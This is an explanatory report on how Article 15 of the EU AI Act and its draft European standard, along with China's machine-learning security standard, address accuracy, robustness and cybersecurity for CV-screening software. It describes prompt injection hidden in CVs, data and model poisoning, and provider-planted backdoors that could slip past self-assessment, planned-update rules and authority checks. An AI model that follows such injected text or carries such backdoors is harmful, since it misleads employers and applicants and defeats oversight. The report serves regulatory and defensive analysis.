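The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it moved the starting date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before their starting date, unless their design later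 changes significantly, which gives a company with a weak product a reason to release it before that date.

### The wording of Article 15

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. For the screening software, accuracy could mean how often it shortlists the applicants a good recruiter would choose. Robustness is resilience to errors and faults, such as a badly scanned CV. Cybersecurity is resilience against outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, such as an applicant who hides an instruction to the model in their CV.

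The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text, which names five threats:

- data poisoning, such as false records among the past hiring decisions used for training
- model poisoning, such as a backdoor in a language model that the developer bought
- adversarial examples or model evasion, such as a CV altered to mislead the model
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting earlier applicants' details
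- model flaws, which the article doesn't explain

Where appropriate, the system needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks. The article requires more than prevention, so it evidently allows for some attacks to succeed. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction fits its description of an input designed to make the model make a mistake.

Much of this depends on judgement. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults, while protection against attacks must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Software that automatically rejects applicants presumably needs stronger protection than software that only sorts applications into folders. The article doesn't specify a failure rate for either, or how many attempts an attacker gets.

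### Before the sale

Under the Act, a software company that sells its screening program to a chain of shops is the provider, and the chain is the deployer. The provider is responsible for most of the work required before the sale.

The provider starts with risk management under Article 9, which continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

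For example, the provider might set a limit of 1% on how often hidden instructions can get an unsuitable applicant onto the shortlist. If it tests 300 independent CVs containing such instructions and none succeeds, the 3/n rule from the discussion of clean tests gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. But the provider itself chose the attacks, the metric and the threshold.

The provider also has to check its training data, run a quality management system, and write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The instructions for the chain must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. If the software runs on another company's language model, the provider is still responsible for the whole system and needs a written agreement with that company about the information the company will supply.

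The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, the assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such checks.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before the sale |
|---|---|
| Screening job applicants, scoring credit and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
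| Biometric systems without those standards | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

The provider of the screening software checks its own quality system, documentation and development process, and no outsider has to test the program before it enters use. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

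Self-assessment is a poor defence against a dishonest provider. In Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example, the firm that planted the backdoor would also sign the declaration. Article 15's cybersecurity rule concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it doesn't clearly cover a backdoor that the provider planted for itself. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and, under certain conditions, data and source code. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But an authority has to investigate first, and the proofs about undetectable backdoors suggest that it might still miss the backdoor.

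### Once the shops use it

The software must record events automatically. The provider and the chain must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If an applicant complains after eight months, the record of the decision may already have been deleted.

The chain must assign human oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and the provider must design the software so that these people can override or stop it. The overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

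How much recruiters catch depends on which applications they review. If 2,000 people apply and the software rejects 1,900, reviewing every rejection at two minutes each takes about 63 hours, so a busy recruiter will probably read only the 100 shortlisted CVs. That could expose an unsuitable applicant who used a hidden instruction, but not a good applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. Reviewing 100 random rejections as well takes a little over three hours. If 5% of rejections are wrong, that sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one, though the recruiter still has to recognise the mistake.

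The chain must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The chain monitors the system's performance and reports any problems to the provider.

The provider must itself carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. This monitoring follows a plan included in the technical documentation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the Commission still had to issue guidance on post-market monitoring, risk management and quality management.

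The provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The Act limits these to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and in most cases within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for the cause.

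Many successful attacks would not meet this definition. A hidden instruction that gets one unqualified applicant an interview probably doesn't violate anyone's fundamental rights. If poisoned training data makes the software reject women, the provider would probably have to report it as discrimination. The authority will therefore learn of attacks that cause serious harm, but only the provider will know about many of the smaller ones that might have given warning.

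### Systems that keep learning or change

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after they are sold to remove or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions. Suppose a company uses such a system to shortlist job applicants, and by chance 12 of its first 20 successful hires attended one college and eight attended another. If the system learns to prefer the first college and shortlists only its graduates, the company will hire no more graduates of the second. The next round of training data will contain no evidence that the preference was a mistake.

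The provider also needs a new conformity assessment after an update that counts as a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count if the provider set them out in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

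So the provider could write that the software will retrain each month on recruiters' decisions, and that a new version will go live only if its accuracy on held-out CVs stays within one percentage point of the old one's. Monthly updates within those limits need no new assessment, which is practical because a full assessment every month would discourage useful corrections. But a backdoor would hardly change average accuracy, so a poisoned update could pass as a planned one. Although the plan didn't include the poisoning, the provider wouldn't know there was anything to reassess.

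The chain takes on the provider's duties if it makes the substantial modification. So does any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or turns a general tool into one. A shop manager who sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could make the chain a provider without realising it.

### The European cybersecurity standard

The Act leaves technical detail to standards, which the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. If the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. Providers may choose another method, but they must then show that it is good enough.

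The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, as Nolte and colleagues note. The draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rules, prEN 18282, opened for public comment more than a year later, in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the comment period as 15 May to 14 July. The draft carries a warning that it isn't yet a European Standard. Drafts on AI risk management and logging also went out for comment in May.

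To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If national members respond positively to a draft, the two bodies can publish it without the usual formal vote, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. They could therefore publish a standard before December 2027 that still has known faults.

The CEN and CENELEC draft is much more specific than Article 15. For each of the five threats, it groups measures under the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 omits, and extends data poisoning to information that a system retrieves while in use. The draft has sections on red-teaming, on what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks. It also lists the points in a system's life that trigger tests.

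According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Yet the section on acceptance criteria, which covers what counts as a pass, takes up less than one of the draft's more than 50 pages. That leaves little room for thresholds suited to a medical scanner, a credit model and a screening program. The introduction also allows providers to substitute other techniques for those that aren't reasonably attainable, if they justify this in the technical documentation.

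### China's standard for machine-learning algorithms

China finished a general standard for assessing the security of machine learning algorithms earlier. Its state agencies for market regulation and standards, SAMR and SAC, issued GB/T 42888-2023, *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), which took effect on 1 March 2024.

State institutes, universities and companies including Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent wrote its first draft, TC260's *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021). So the people who would have to apply the tests helped write them, which probably made the tests more practical but may also have made them easier to pass.

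The final version of the standard begins with security principles and levels of requirement. It then sets out requirements and matching assessment methods for algorithm technology and for services that use it. An assessor prepares, draws up a plan, carries it out, reaches a result and writes a report. The standard covers an algorithm from design to retirement, with extra requirements for online services that recommend content, rank or filter items, generate material, or make scheduling decisions. These extra requirements could apply to a job site that ranks candidates.

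The "T" in its number marks a recommended standard, which Chinese law doesn't make compulsory by itself. Algorithm providers can use it to assess themselves, and regulators can use it as a reference. It gains influence when other documents build on it. A 2025 standard from the Internet Society of China on managing recommendation algorithms makes it an essential reference. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (四川省网络空间安全协会, 2025) drafted a local standard to be consistent with it and included a chapter on methods for testing adversarial attacks.

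Those two are also voluntary. Separate rules, binding since March 2022, require security assessments from recommendation services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It is harder to judge how strictly the details are enforced. The American research centre CSET translated another Chinese standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology*, and says in a note that it is unclear whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced.

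The European and Chinese approaches differ most in whether the legal duty or the test came first. The EU passed a binding duty and is still writing the tests for it, while China has published an assessment method that can support several duties but doesn't create any. A Chinese provider can start an assessment today, but passing it doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that a European provider would get by meeting an accepted standard.

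### Whether anyone can measure the required resilience

Critics object that Article 15 requires a level of resilience although there is no settled way to measure it. Nolte and colleagues argue that its vague terms make it hard to tell engineers what the law requires. They point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance or explain what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness. Suppose one program's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% under attack, and another's falls from 82% to 79%. The article gives no rule for choosing between the first program, which is still more accurate, and the second, which is more consistent.

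They also object to how the Act divides robustness from cybersecurity. It assigns accidental causes to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity, whereas the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both under cybersecurity. If invisible text in a CV misleads the screening software, the failure concerns robustness when the text came from an old template and cybersecurity when the applicant added it on purpose, even though the input and the wrong answer are the same. The confusion matters in practice because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

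Research on robustness doesn't settle what level of robustness is right, because a model's score under attack depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the sentence on benchmarks doesn't mention cybersecurity.

The usual reply is that the law requires proportionate effort rather than a guaranteed result. The law firm Lewis Silkin finds "some element of proportionality" in Article 15 because protection must suit the risks and circumstances. The draft European standard similarly describes its measures as evidence-based and in line with the state of the art, and doesn't promise protection against every attack. A fixed number in the law could also quickly become outdated or lead developers to train their systems for one test.

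This is a good answer to the charge that the law demands the impossible, but it is less helpful to the chain of shops, which wants to know how well the software resists attack. A provider can follow a careful process and still sell a weak system, and the paperwork may not show that it is weak. For example, the checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes-or-no check that the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, which a provider could pass even if the results were poor.

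Regulators could narrow this gap without setting a single threshold by requiring providers to report the attacker's knowledge, access and number of attempts with every result. Suppose one provider tests 300 CVs with fixed hidden instructions and reports that none succeeded. Another lets its testers rewrite each instruction up to 100 times and reports that 30 of the 300 eventually worked. The second provider's program may well be safer, but a buyer who sees only "0%" and "10%" will choose the first.
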